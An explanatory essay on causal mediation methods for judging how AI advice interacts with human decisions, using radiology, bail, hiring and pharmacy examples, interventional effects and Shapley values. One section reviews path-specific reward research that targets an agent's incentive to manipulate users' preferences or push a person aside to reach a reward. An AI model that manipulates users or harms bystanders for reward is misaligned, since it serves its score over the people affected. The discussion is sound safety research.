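Software that decides alone can find far more tumours than radiologists who see its marks but don't take a second look. Suppose the hospital called back every patient whose scan the software marked. Every scan in the example contains a tumour, so if the software marked them all, it would find all 1,000. (The hospital might also call back many healthy patients, but the example leaves out false alarms.) With a mark and no second look, radiologists find 150. An analyst who put 1.00 into the table in place of 0.15 would calculate an additive interaction of 0.80 − 1.00 − 0.25 + 0.10 = −0.35 instead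 of 0.50. The software and the radiologist would seem to hinder each other, even though a mark and a second look together raise detection by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

An AI-alone arm instead measures what would happen if the hospital stopped asking radiologists. McLaughlin and Spiess use this comparison to split the result of assisted decisions into two parts. The first is the result if people followed every recommendation and decided as usual when there was none. The second, which they call the response effect, is the gain or loss from people doing something else. If the software marks every scan, the first part is 1.00 and the response effect is −0.395, which gives the assisted result of 0.605.

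The response effect is negative here because radiologists fail to act on good marks. It would be positive if they overruled bad marks using information the software lacked. McLaughlin and Spiess's split is useful for choosing between assistance and automation, but the −0.395 is neither the radiologist's share of the outcome nor one of the four components.

### Falling short of the better partner

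Several reviews compare the performance of people with AI, people alone and AI alone. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, Hemmer and colleagues (2021) found 53 articles that reported all three results, and the combination did best in only 16. In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks.

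*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a later paper on judging whether two photographs show the same person, similarly reports that people with AI help were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of the earlier studies it discusses. Its three preregistered experiments varied the task design, the form of the AI's predictions and the context of the decision, and included a baseline condition without AI.

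These findings matter to anyone deciding whether to keep a person involved, but they don't show that interaction is absent or harmful. The scan example has an additive interaction of 0.50. In a review, it would still count as a case where the combination failed to beat the better partner, because radiologists with marks find fewer tumours than the software would if it called everyone back.

The combination can also do better. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions, and randomly varied which algorithm gave the recommendations. The applicants were invented and their abilities were known, so the researchers could score rejections as well as hires, which the bail researchers could not do.

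Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their judgment than with recommendations designed to be the best decisions in themselves. The most helpful algorithm assumed that people would follow it only when they were unsure. Participants who had its help outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm alone. How much people gained from an algorithm therefore depended on how well its design anticipated their response. However, the task was hypothetical, and a manager who has met the applicants may respond differently.

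### When the advice is wrong

The value of AI output can also depend on whether it is correct and how the AI presents its confidence. In the trial *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, pharmacists checked whether medications had been filled correctly. The trial randomised 31 pharmacists to a "black box" AI or one that conveyed its uncertainty, and analysed 15 in each group. The data include 2,449 checks without AI, 1,365 with the black-box AI and 1,391 with the uncertainty-aware AI.

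Bad advice from the black-box AI made pharmacists less accurate. The uncertainty-aware AI protected them against bad advice to approve a wrongly filled medication. It also generally sped up their decisions, while the black-box AI slowed them down.

An average over all checks would mix good advice with bad and could make either system look better or worse, depending on how often it was wrong. Although there were many checks, they came from only 30 pharmacists, so a few unusual people could strongly influence the comparison between the two systems.

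Neither this trial nor the others discussed so far controlled how people responded to the AI's advice. Pharmacists who accepted bad advice may have differed from those who rejected it in experience, tiredness or trust in software. The results show how the AI changed the pharmacists' accuracy, but not what would have happened if the same pharmacists had responded differently to the same advice.

### Randomising the AI output does not randomise the response

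If M is the final decision, all four cells occur in the bail trial. With the PSA hidden, the judge imposed cash bail 238 times and released 705 people, compared with 243 and 705 when it was shown. But the judge, not the researchers, chose who got cash bail, and presumably released people who seemed less risky. Comparing the two groups therefore can't measure the effect of cash bail. Adjusting for the recorded facts may not be enough because, as D'Amour notes, people can also base decisions on things nobody wrote down.

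The same selection could spoil a trial of marked scans without leaving any trace in its results. Suppose half of the tumours are easy to see and half are hard, and radiologists go back to marked scans more often when the tumour is easy:

| Marked scans | Chance of a second look | Tumour found with second look | Tumour found without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 50% | 0.53 | 0.12 |
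| As recorded in the trial | 70% | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bottom row is the same as in the original example. An analyst who took it at face value would conclude that requiring a second look at every marked scan, instead of forbidding it, would raise the detection rate by 0.65. The rate would actually rise by 0.53, from 0.21 to 0.74. The analyst's figure is 0.12 too high because the scans that get a second look tend to be the easy ones. The estimated total effect of the marks would still be correct, since the trial randomised the marks.

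The trials described so far all randomised some feature of the AI output and left the response to the participants:

| Trial | What chance determined | Cases without AI output | Who chose the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Whether the judge saw the PSA | Yes | The judge |
| Hiring | Which algorithm advised the participant | Yes | The participant |
| Pharmacists | Which type of AI helped | Yes | The pharmacist |

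In principle, researchers could also randomise the response, requiring second looks in some cases and forbidding them in others. This would give all four detection rates directly, as long as a required second look is as careful as a voluntary one. In a courtroom, however, randomising the response would mean imposing cash bail on defendants at random.

### Encouraging a response

A less drastic approach is an encouragement design, in which researchers encourage a response in randomly chosen cases but don't require it. For example, the hospital could show a reminder to look again on a random half of the scans, chosen independently of the marks. Suppose the reminder raises the rate of second looks from 20% to 60% on unmarked scans and from 70% to 90% on marked ones.

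| | Detection without reminder | Detection with reminder | Gain | Extra second looks | Gain per extra second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 0.130 | 0.190 | 0.060 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Mark | 0.605 | 0.735 | 0.130 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Dividing the gain in detection by the increase in second looks gives the effect of a second look, which is 0.15 without a mark and 0.65 with one. The difference, 0.50, is the additive interaction. The hospital didn't have to force radiologists to look again or prevent them from doing so, and the calculation doesn't compare those who chose to look again with those who didn't.

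This method uses the reminder as what economists call an instrument. It works only if the reminder affects detection solely by prompting second looks and never discourages anyone from taking one. If the reminder also made radiologists more careful on their first look, the estimated effect of the second look would wrongly include that improvement.

Even if both conditions hold, the two figures may describe different kinds of scan. The 0.15 applies to the 40% of unmarked scans where the reminder made a difference, and the 0.65 to the 20% of marked scans where it did. After a mark, the radiologists who still need a reminder might be the ones who distrust the software, and they might gain little from looking again. The difference between the two figures would then reflect both the interaction and a difference between the groups. In the example, the figures are correct only because second looks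 are unrelated to how easy the tumour is to see.

The bail trial is a kind of encouragement design, because a recommendation encourages a particular decision. McLaughlin and Spiess also treat recommendations as instruments. Such a trial can show the effect of a decision on people for whom the recommendation changed it, but not how the recommendation combined with the judge's reasoning, because the design doesn't encourage a particular way of reaching the decision.

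### Reading the same scan twice

In a crossover trial, the same person works both with and without the AI output. In the strongest version, a radiologist reads each scan twice, once with the AI's mark and once without it, perhaps some weeks apart and in random order. If the first reading does not influence the second, the trial shows for each scan whether the radiologist would look again, and whether they would find the tumour, with and without the mark.

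In the scan example, this would sort the 1,000 scans into the three groups described earlier. But the trial couldn't divide the 350 extra detections between the mark and the second look, because they come from scans that get a second look only if marked. That would require results for those scans with a mark but no second look, and with a second look but no mark, and neither reading provides them.

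The larger worry is carryover from one reading to the next. A radiologist may remember a scan, and may also have learned from the AI's marks where such tumours tend to be. Waiting longer between readings makes scans easier to forget but gives the radiologist more time to change in other ways. Randomising the order lets researchers compare people who began with marks and people who began without, but it doesn't undo what they learned.

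A quicker alternative is to ask people for a judgment, show them the AI output and then let them revise it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tests whether the order matters. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants' guilt with the help of an AI system that gave wrong assessments. Some had to judge before seeing the assessment, and others saw it first. The hypothesis was that judging first would make people more accurate and less likely to go along with the errors.

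This design comes close to randomising the response, because the order can change how people use the same output. It also records what people think before they see the output. But if the hypothesis is right, committing to a judgment changes how a person responds to the AI afterwards. Their revised judgment then differs from the one they would have made if they had seen the assessment first, so the before-and-after difference doesn't measure the AI's effect in ordinary use. The participants were also laypeople, not officials who make such decisions for a living.

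### When people learn during the trial

Most trials treat the human response as fixed, although people's responses change as they gain experience with a system. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 (19%) dealt with such changes. They show that randomising each decision separately, a common design, generally gives a biased estimate of what would happen if people always had the algorithm's help.

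To see why, suppose radiologists get tired of marks and nothing else changes. If every scan is marked, the share of marked scans they look at again eventually falls from 70% to 30%. In a trial that marks a random half of the scans, they see fewer marks, so the share falls only to 50%. The trial would find a detection rate of 0.475 on marked scans and a total effect of 0.345. After the hospital started marking every scan, the effect would be 0.215. The trial's estimate would be correct for its own conditions but would overstate the benefit of full use by 60%.

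The bail trial also randomised each decision separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests, so that no person appeared twice and it was more plausible that one case didn't affect another. But the judge still saw the PSA in some cases and could have applied what they learned from it to the others. According to Wang and Baiocchi, an earlier analysis of the trial tested for such spillovers and found none, though its authors acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect them.

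Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the algorithm's help, some never have it, some gain it at different times, and the rest lose it at different times. Researchers can estimate the global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects in a single trial by comparing people with different histories at the same point in time.

Under this design, a trial with five periods needs ten schedules, and fewer people remain available for the global comparison as the trial goes on. Researchers who care only about the global effect can estimate it more efficiently by giving half the people help throughout and the other half none. Wang and Baiocchi recommend their design when there are many decision-makers and good reason to expect their behaviour to change. The design randomises people's history with the algorithm, but not what they do after seeing a particular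 recommendation.

Learning can also change which of two kinds of assistance works better. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical example in which an algorithm selects which of three medical tests a doctor uses. The doctor badly overrates the most informative test, but learns its true value after using it once. If the algorithm selects all three tests, the doctor's squared error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. If it leaves out the misread test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that. Leaving out the test therefore gives a lower total error over two patients (0.1825 against 0.2525) but a higher one over three (0.2725 against 0.2525). A trial that stopped after two patients would favour the policy that is worse for any doctor who sees three or more.

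Wang and Baiocchi suggest using the signs of the effects to decide what to fix. If an algorithm does harm at first but helps later, people may need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first but less later, they may be relying on it too much or starting to ignore it. The effects alone don't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the people involved.

In the scan example, an analyst could learn more by recording second looks as well as detections. Suppose detection on marked scans falls from 0.605 to 0.345. Radiologists may be looking again at only 30% of marked scans, but as carefully as before, in which case the additive interaction is still 0.50. Or they may still be looking again at 70% but have become careless, finding the tumour in only 43% of second looks at marked scans, in which case the additive interaction has fallen to 0.13. Reminders to look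 again could restore most of the benefit in the first case, but would do much less in the second.

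## Interventional effects, which replace the human response with a random draw

To split the effect of a mark into components, an analyst needs to know how a radiologist who saw the mark would have responded without it. Trials rarely show this, and cross-world independence only substitutes an assumption for the missing information. Interventional effects avoid the problem by replacing each radiologist's own response with a random draw. The analyst asks what would happen if the decision to look again at a marked scan were made at random, with the same probability as on unmarked scans. This replaces the question of what would happen if each radiologist treated the marked scan as they would have without the mark.

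### The random draw

Let G(a) be a random draw from the responses of similar people under AI output a. People count as similar if they match on characteristics the analyst measured before the output appeared, such as years of experience. Nguyen and colleagues describe the draw as pooling the responses of everyone in such a group and giving each person one at random. If a group of radiologists would look again at 70% of marked scans, G(1) equals 1 with probability 0.70 for each of them, including any who would never choose to look again.

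The definitions have the same form as those of the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, with G in place of M:

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

Overall effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins introduced the name "overall effect" in 2014 for the sum of the other two effects. In the scan example, the interventional direct, indirect and overall effects are 0.15, 0.325 and 0.475. They equal the pure direct, total indirect and total effects because the example assumes that second looks are unrelated to how easily a tumour shows.

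The random draw doesn't settle which of the two splits to use, because the mediated interaction of 0.25 still has to go somewhere.

The new definitions matter when cross-world independence fails. In the earlier variant, where radiologists who look again unprompted also benefit most from a mark, the pure direct effect is 0.19 and the total indirect effect is 0.285. The interventional direct and indirect effects are still 0.15 and 0.325, because they depend only on the four detection rates and how often radiologists look again. A trial can estimate those quantities, and therefore the interventional effects, even though it can't distinguish the variant from the original.

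### When a mark changes the radiologist's alertness

A mark may also change a common cause of the response and the outcome, such as the radiologist's alertness. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes this dilemma. Ignoring alertness leaves the relationship between second looks and detection confounded, but adjusting for alertness as an ordinary confounder doesn't work either, because the mark changed it.

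Suppose radiologists are alert on half of the marked scans and never on unmarked ones. Unmarked scans keep their original rates, and marked scans have these:

| Marked scans | Chance of a second look | Tumour found with second look | Tumour found without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Not alert | 50% | 0.53 | 0.12 |

If the hospital has recorded alertness, it can calculate the interventional effects in three steps.

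1. Average the detection rates over alertness as it is on marked scans. This gives 0.74 with a second look and 0.21 without.
2. Weight these rates by how often radiologists look again. With second looks at 70%, as on marked scans, the result is 0.70 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.21 = 0.581. With second looks at 20%, as on unmarked scans, it is 0.20 × 0.74 + 0.80 × 0.21 = 0.316.
3. Subtract. The direct effect is 0.316 − 0.13 = 0.186, and the indirect effect is 0.581 − 0.316 = 0.265.

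In symbols, with L for alertness, the first two steps are

E[Y(1, G(a))] = Σₘ Σₗ E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m] × P(L = l | A = 1) × P(M = m | A = a)

Every term comes from a single condition, either marked or unmarked, so the hospital can estimate each of them.

The hospital can't calculate the pure direct effect this way, because its records can't show whether the 20% of scans that get a second look without a mark are also the ones where a mark would make the radiologist alert. If they all are, the pure direct effect is 0.21, and if none are, it is 0.162.

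However, the overall interventional effect is only 0.451, while the marks actually raise detection by 0.475. Alert radiologists look again more often and also gain more from it (0.65 against 0.41 for the others). A random draw that ignores alertness removes this association, which lowers the estimated effect by 0.024.

The method also works only if someone has measured alertness. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain*, a study of Korean panel data, used interventional effects because cross-world independence was not credible there. The data didn't include how severe people's illness was or how intensively doctors treated it, both of which could affect pain and spending. The study acknowledges that its effects remain well defined despite these factors but don't adjust for them.

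### Second looks that go where they help

The gap between the two totals can be much larger than 0.024. Suppose half of the radiologists look again at marked scans and the other half never look again. A second look at a marked scan helps only the first half:

| Radiologists | Look again at a marked scan | Marked scan, no second look | Marked scan, second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Yes | Missed | Found |
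| Other half | No | Missed | Missed |

Radiologists don't look again at unmarked scans. They find 50 tumours in 100 scans if the scans are marked and none if they are unmarked, so the total effect is 0.5.

A lottery with the same odds would also produce 50 second looks per 100 marked scans, but who looks again would no longer depend on whether it helps. Radiologists who gain nothing from looking again would make 25 of the second looks. Only the other 25 would find a tumour, so the overall effect is 0.25.

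Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, give a formula for the size of this loss. For a yes-or-no response and a randomised AI output,

Total indirect effect − interventional indirect effect = Cov[M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The two quantities multiplied here are how much the mark changes a radiologist's response and how much a second look would help that radiologist on a marked scan. In this example both are 1 for half of the radiologists and 0 for the rest, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference between the two direct effects is also a covariance, between M(0) and the additive interaction. It is zero here because nobody looks again without a mark.

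### An indirect effect that nobody has

The error can also go the other way. Suppose half of the radiologists are novices who look again at every marked scan but still fail to recognise the tumour. The other half are experts who would recognise it if they looked again at a marked scan, but they trust their first impression and never do.

| Radiologists | Look again at a marked scan | Marked scan, no second look | Marked scan, second look |
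|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| Experts | No | Missed | Found |

As before, nobody looks again at an unmarked scan or finds a tumour in one. The marks make novices look again but don't change what novices find, and they don't make experts look again. No radiologist has an indirect effect, and the total effect is zero.

The lottery, however, would make half of the experts look again at a marked scan, and they would find the tumour. That is 25 tumours per 100 scans, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25. Yu and colleagues give the same numbers for a population divided in this way. The 0.25 is a correct forecast of what the hospital would gain by choosing half of the marked scans at random and requiring a second look at those. It is not a benefit the marks already bring by prompting second looks, and a manager who read it that way would be paying for software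 that has no effect.

Both examples illustrate the definition of interventional effects, not what an analyst would estimate from the hospital's records. Radiologist type influences both second looks and detection, so the analyst would have to measure it anyway as a confounder, and would then draw the response at random within each type. In the first example, the responsive radiologists would always draw a second look and the others never would, which gives the correct 0.5. In the second, novices would always draw a second look and experts never would, which gives the correct zero.

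### The sharp-null criterion

This repair works only for characteristics that the AI output doesn't change. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves that without the repair, interventional effects can suggest mediation where there is none, even when an analyst estimates them perfectly.

Miles begins with a requirement for any measure of an indirect effect, called the sharp-null criterion. The measure must be zero if the change in response that the AI output causes makes no difference to the outcome for any individual, that is, if Y(a, M(1)) = Y(a, M(0)) for every person, both for a = 0 and for a = 1. The total indirect effect meets the criterion because it is an average of individual differences, all of which are zero in that case.

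Some researchers reject quantities such as Y(1, M(0)), which combine two conflicting conditions. Miles offers them a weaker criterion that doesn't use such quantities. It requires the measure to be zero if each person either never changes their response or would have the same outcome whatever their response. The experts and novices fit this description, so an interventional effect of 0.25 violates this criterion too.

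Miles constructs a case with a variable like alertness to prove that interventional effects can fail even when they are identifiable. In the scan version of this case, marks make half of the radiologists alert. The other half are alert without marks, but marks make them complacent.

- The radiologists whom marks make alert find every tumour in a marked scan at first glance and miss every tumour in an unmarked one. They look again at 90% of marked scans and 10% of unmarked ones, but it never changes what they find.
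- The radiologists whom marks make complacent find a tumour if and only if they look again. They do so on 90% of scans, and a mark never changes whether they look again at a particular scan.

No radiologist has an indirect effect, but the overall frequency of second looks is 90% with marks and 50% without. Since a second look helps half of the radiologists, the interventional indirect effect is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. By choosing other rates, Miles can bring it arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25 while the true indirect effect remains zero for everyone.

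Drawing responses within each recorded level of alertness doesn't help, because it matches two different types of radiologist. Those who are alert on marked scans are the ones whom marks make alert, while those who are alert on unmarked scans are the ones whom marks would make complacent. If the hospital marks a random half of the scans, this version of the effect is 0.40, even further from zero. One could instead base each draw on how alert the radiologist would be under the condition that the draw imitates. Miles shows that this restores the total indirect effect, but that it can no longer be identified from data.

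He also proves that if we don't assume cross-world independence, interventional effects can fail the criterion even when the AI output changes no such common cause. So an analyst who drops that assumption can't be sure that a non-zero interventional effect means anyone's response carried part of the effect.

### An HIV-treatment example

Miles illustrates the consequences with data on people with HIV whom a Harvard programme treated in Nigeria. He compares a combination of antiretroviral drugs containing zidovudine with one containing tenofovir. The mediator is how consistently patients took their pills. The outcome is treatment failure, meaning that repeated tests found too much virus in the blood.

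An earlier analysis estimated the indirect effect at 0.0014, which was not statistically significant. Miles treats this figure as the true value for illustration. Read as an interventional effect, it means that if all patients took zidovudine, their risk of failure would be 0.14 percentage points higher with adherence drawn at random from the levels expected under zidovudine than from those expected under tenofovir. Each patient's draw would come from patients with the same baseline characteristics, such as age and viral load.

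According to Miles, this would not be evidence that adherence mediates the effect of the drugs for even one patient. The drugs may cause side effects, which could affect both whether patients keep taking their pills and whether the treatment fails. Side effects would then play the same role as alertness in the scan example.

### The readings that remain

Miles still accepts interventional effects as comparisons between two policies, each of which sets the AI output and then assigns responses at random. On this reading, the 0.325 in the scan example is what a hospital with marks would gain if a lottery sent 70% of scans for a second look instead of 20%.

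He also accepts reading the interventional direct effect as a weighted average of the controlled direct effects, which are 0.05 if nobody looks again and 0.55 if everybody does. Radiologists look again 20% of the time without marks, so the weighted average is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.15. This reading requires only that fixing the response at each level makes sense.

Interventional effects can still measure mediation under further assumptions. The interventional and total indirect effects are equal if exposure and mediator do not interact on average among people who have the same measured characteristics and would respond the same way without the exposure. But then researchers can estimate the total indirect effect itself, so they gain little from the random draw. The no-interaction assumption would also rule out the scan example. The interventional effect meets the sharp-null criterion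 if the response affects the outcome for every individual, though Miles thinks researchers would rarely know this.

### How unusual are the counterexamples?

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such counterexamples in 2017. They argued that it would take "extremely unusual settings" for the interventional indirect effect to be non-zero when nobody has an indirect effect. The exposure would have to change the response only in people whose response doesn't affect the outcome. In a real hospital, a mark would probably lead at least a few radiologists to look again and find something.

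Miles replies that anyone who relies on this should state it as an assumption. He also proves that, even with some overlap, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. In a simplified version of his case, 10% of radiologists look again only at marked scans and find the tumour as a result. Another 50% look again only at unmarked scans, which makes no difference to what they find. The remaining 40% never look again, although a second look would help them. The true indirect effect of the marks is 0.10, and they harm nobody. But 10% of radiologists look again with marks and 50% without, and a second look would help half of all radiologists. The interventional indirect effect is therefore −0.40 × 0.5 = −0.20.

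Yu and colleagues argue that the problem extends well beyond extreme cases. A difference arises whenever people who respond more also tend to benefit more, or less, from responding, which could easily be common. They propose a test that compares the total effect with the overall effect, both of which researchers can estimate without assuming cross-world independence. If they differ, at least one interventional effect must differ from its ordinary counterpart.

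Yu and colleagues applied the test to Moving to Opportunity, a US trial that randomly offered families in poor neighbourhoods housing vouchers to move to less poor ones. The outcome was a mental health score, and the mediators were neighbourhood poverty and how often families moved. The total effect was 0.084, but the overall effect was 0.002. The families best able to use a voucher to reach a better neighbourhood may also benefit most from living there, and assigning neighbourhoods at random would break that link. Yu and colleagues call the estimates purely illustrative because they had no access to the restricted version of the data.

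A hospital could run the same test, and in the alertness example it would find totals of 0.475 and 0.451. But passing the test proves little, because the pathway effects can differ even when the totals match. In the variant where the radiologists who look again unprompted benefit most from marks, both totals are 0.475, but the direct and indirect effects each differ by 0.04, in opposite directions.

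Researchers often overlook this distinction. Yu and colleagues report that Sarvet and colleagues reviewed 16 applied studies of interventional effects in 2023, and that all 16 contained statements that blurred the difference between these effects and ordinary ones.

### Interventional effects as answers to policy questions

The strongest defence of interventional effects is that they were never meant to explain a total effect. Nguyen and colleagues argue that researchers who want to explain the total effect should use the ordinary direct and indirect effects, and that interventional effects are for questions about what would happen under a new policy. They don't consider it a limitation that interventional effects don't add up to the total effect.

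In the example of a college preparation programme, the developers may want to know how well the programme would work without the parts that build students' self-awareness. The interventional direct effect gives an approximate answer. A reduced programme might leave the group with the same distribution of self-awareness as having no programme, even though nobody could make each student exactly as self-aware as that student would have been without it. The answer is approximate because removing those parts would probably affect other things too.

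On this view, we can also consider odds other than those with and without the AI output. Suppose a hospital that uses marks expects staff shortages to reduce second looks at marked scans from 70% to 45%, halfway to the rate without marks. If the shortages affect all scans alike, the detection rate would fall to 0.55 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.4425. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a school programme reduces the bullying of sexual minority students, but not to the level that other students experience.

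Some researchers describe the hypothetical policy as a target trial, the randomised trial they would run if they could. *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* (2019) describes a policymaker who can act on only one of several mediators and wants to know which would bring the largest benefit. Two arms of the trial set only the exposure and let the mediators follow naturally. Further arms expose everyone and each shift one mediator to the distribution it would have without the exposure.

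*Causal machine learning for high-dimensional mediation analysis using interventional effects* (2025) uses the same approach with many mediators and allows a change in one to affect later ones. For instance, a rule that increased second looks might also lead radiologists to consult colleagues more often. An analyst who holds consultations fixed answers a different question from one who lets them change, so the hospital has to specify which policy it means.

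Under the policy reading, the loss of 0.25 in the first two-type example is a correct prediction for a hospital that assigns second looks by lottery. Half of the second looks would go to radiologists who can't use them, so detection would fall. The prediction doesn't apply when radiologists decide for themselves whether to take a second look, as they normally do, so the interventional effect is often a poor description of what the software is doing now.

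A version that goes back to the statistician Lok uses the lottery only for the intermediate condition, so the two parts add up to the total effect. In the alertness example, the direct effect is 0.316 − 0.13 = 0.186 and the indirect effect is 0.605 − 0.316 = 0.289. However, this indirect effect includes the loss from drawing responses at random. Suppose half of the radiologists always look again and the other half never do, with or without marks, and a second look at a marked scan helps only those who take one. The marks change nobody's response, but the indirect effect is 0.25 by the formula that Yu and colleagues give.

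Díaz (2023), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, accepts Miles's criticism and looks for a measure that avoids it. Díaz changes the information that passes from one variable to another, rather than changing a variable such as the second look. The approach is modelled on audit studies, in which researchers send employers CVs with randomly chosen names to see how perceived race affects hiring. The researchers change what the employer learns about an applicant without changing anyone's race.

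Díaz replaces the information along a chosen path with random noise and calculates how much the relationship between cause and outcome weakens. The resulting measures are zero when nothing operates through that path, and researchers can estimate them even if the exposure changes a common cause of mediator and outcome. But Díaz calls them descriptive, because they don't identify which action would produce a different outcome. A hospital could use them to learn whether marks work through second looks, but it would still need something like an interventional effect to decide how many second looks to require.

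### Rewarding an AI only for some of its effects

Direct effects can also serve as a training objective. A system trained to maximise a reward may learn to influence people because that is an easy way to get the reward. For example, a recommendation system can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose rewarding an AI only for effects that do not pass through a protected variable, such as users' preferences.

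They call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are an example, since designers may be unable to say which beliefs a system should encourage, or may think it wrong to encourage any. To remove the incentive to change such a variable, the designers choose a default action, such as doing nothing, and calculate how the variable would develop under it. They then score every action as though the variable had developed that way, so changing users' beliefs does not raise an action's score.

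*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) links this idea to a formal account of intention, in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. A path-specific objective leaves the agent's influence on the protected variable out of the score, so changing that variable no longer helps the agent achieve its goal. The agent can still change the variable, but only as a side effect.

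In the scan example, suppose developers reward a marking system for the tumours that radiologists find, but not for changing whether radiologists look again. If they hold second looks at the level without AI, the reward for marking is 0.15, the pure direct effect. If they hold second looks at the level with marks, the reward is 0.40, the total direct effect.

This choice can determine what the system learns to do. Suppose it can show a plain mark, a flashing mark that attracts more second looks but obscures part of the scan, or an arrow that helps more at first glance but less on a second look:

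| Type of mark | Second looks | Found without second look | Found with second look | Actual detection rate | Score at 20% second looks | Score at 70% second looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.605 | 0.280 | 0.605 |
| Flashing | 90% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.645 | 0.260 | 0.535 |
| Arrow | 70% | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.565 | 0.340 | 0.565 |

An ordinary reward favours the flashing mark. Holding second looks at 20% favours the arrow, and holding them at 70% favours the plain mark. (Subtracting the detection rate without a mark turns the plain mark's scores into the 0.15 and 0.40 above, but doesn't change the ranking.)

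The path-specific objective works as intended, since the system no longer gains anything by attracting second looks. But the flashing mark finds the most tumours, and the arrow that replaces it under the 20% baseline finds 80 fewer per 1,000 scans. A hospital would probably be glad if software prompted more second looks, so the second look is a poor variable to protect. The method makes more sense for political beliefs or personal preferences, where a higher reward doesn't show that a change was good for the person.

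### Simulating the default response

To calculate the score, developers must know how people would have responded under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't identify this response when an AI acts over several steps. An early action may change something that affects both the protected variable and the later reward, as alertness affects both second looks and detection. Developers can make the necessary independence assumptions in a simulation they built themselves, but these are harder to justify for real people.

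Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest three approximations. Developers can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the protected variable usually develops, or freeze the variable at its current value. The first two draw the variable at random from a predicted distribution given the current situation, so the score resembles an interventional effect.

Miles's criticism matters less here than for explanation. As long as the draw doesn't depend on the AI's action, the AI can't raise its score by influencing the protected variable, even if the draw pairs people with responses that aren't theirs. This mismatch could still distort the score in other ways. In the first two-type example, a system whose marks led to 50 detections per 100 scans would get credit for only 25 if developers drew second looks at the with-AI rate regardless of radiologist type.

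Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person stands in the way on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, while an agent that treats the person's position as protected takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way.

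The protected agent also adapts to accidents. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short path, which was now open. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty for pushing would also have worked in this world, but their method is for cases in which designers can't specify such a penalty.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them, and those who clicked on an article became more likely to return. The researchers protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. All three approximations slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than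 15% to training time.

Preferences still changed, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. Removing the incentive to influence people makes a system safe only if its unintended influence is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They note that a single bad outcome can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability remains an open problem. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. But if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them, a recommender could do harm just by predicting their interests well.

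## Shapley values, which average over the orders in which causes are added

Shapley values divide any interaction by a fixed rule, whereas interventional effects leave open whether the mediated interaction belongs with the direct or the indirect effect. Each cause gets a number, and the numbers add up to the joint result, so an analyst can turn them into percentages. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. Machine learning researchers now use them to explain which inputs drove a model's prediction.

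### The formula and its axioms

The idea is to add the causes one at a time and record how much each one adds when it joins. Because this can depend on which causes are already there, Shapley averaged over every possible order. In the language of game theory, the causes are players, and a game is a list of the value v(S) that each group of players S achieves. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

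φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

Two players can join in only two orders. Player 1 adds v(1) when it joins first and v(1, 2) − v(2) when it joins second. If an empty group achieves nothing, the average is

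φ₁ = v(1) + ½ × [v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2)]

The bracket is the interaction between the two players, so each player gets its solo value plus half the interaction.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, list four properties, or axioms, that only this rule satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to what they all achieve together.
- Null player: a player that never adds anything to any group gets zero.
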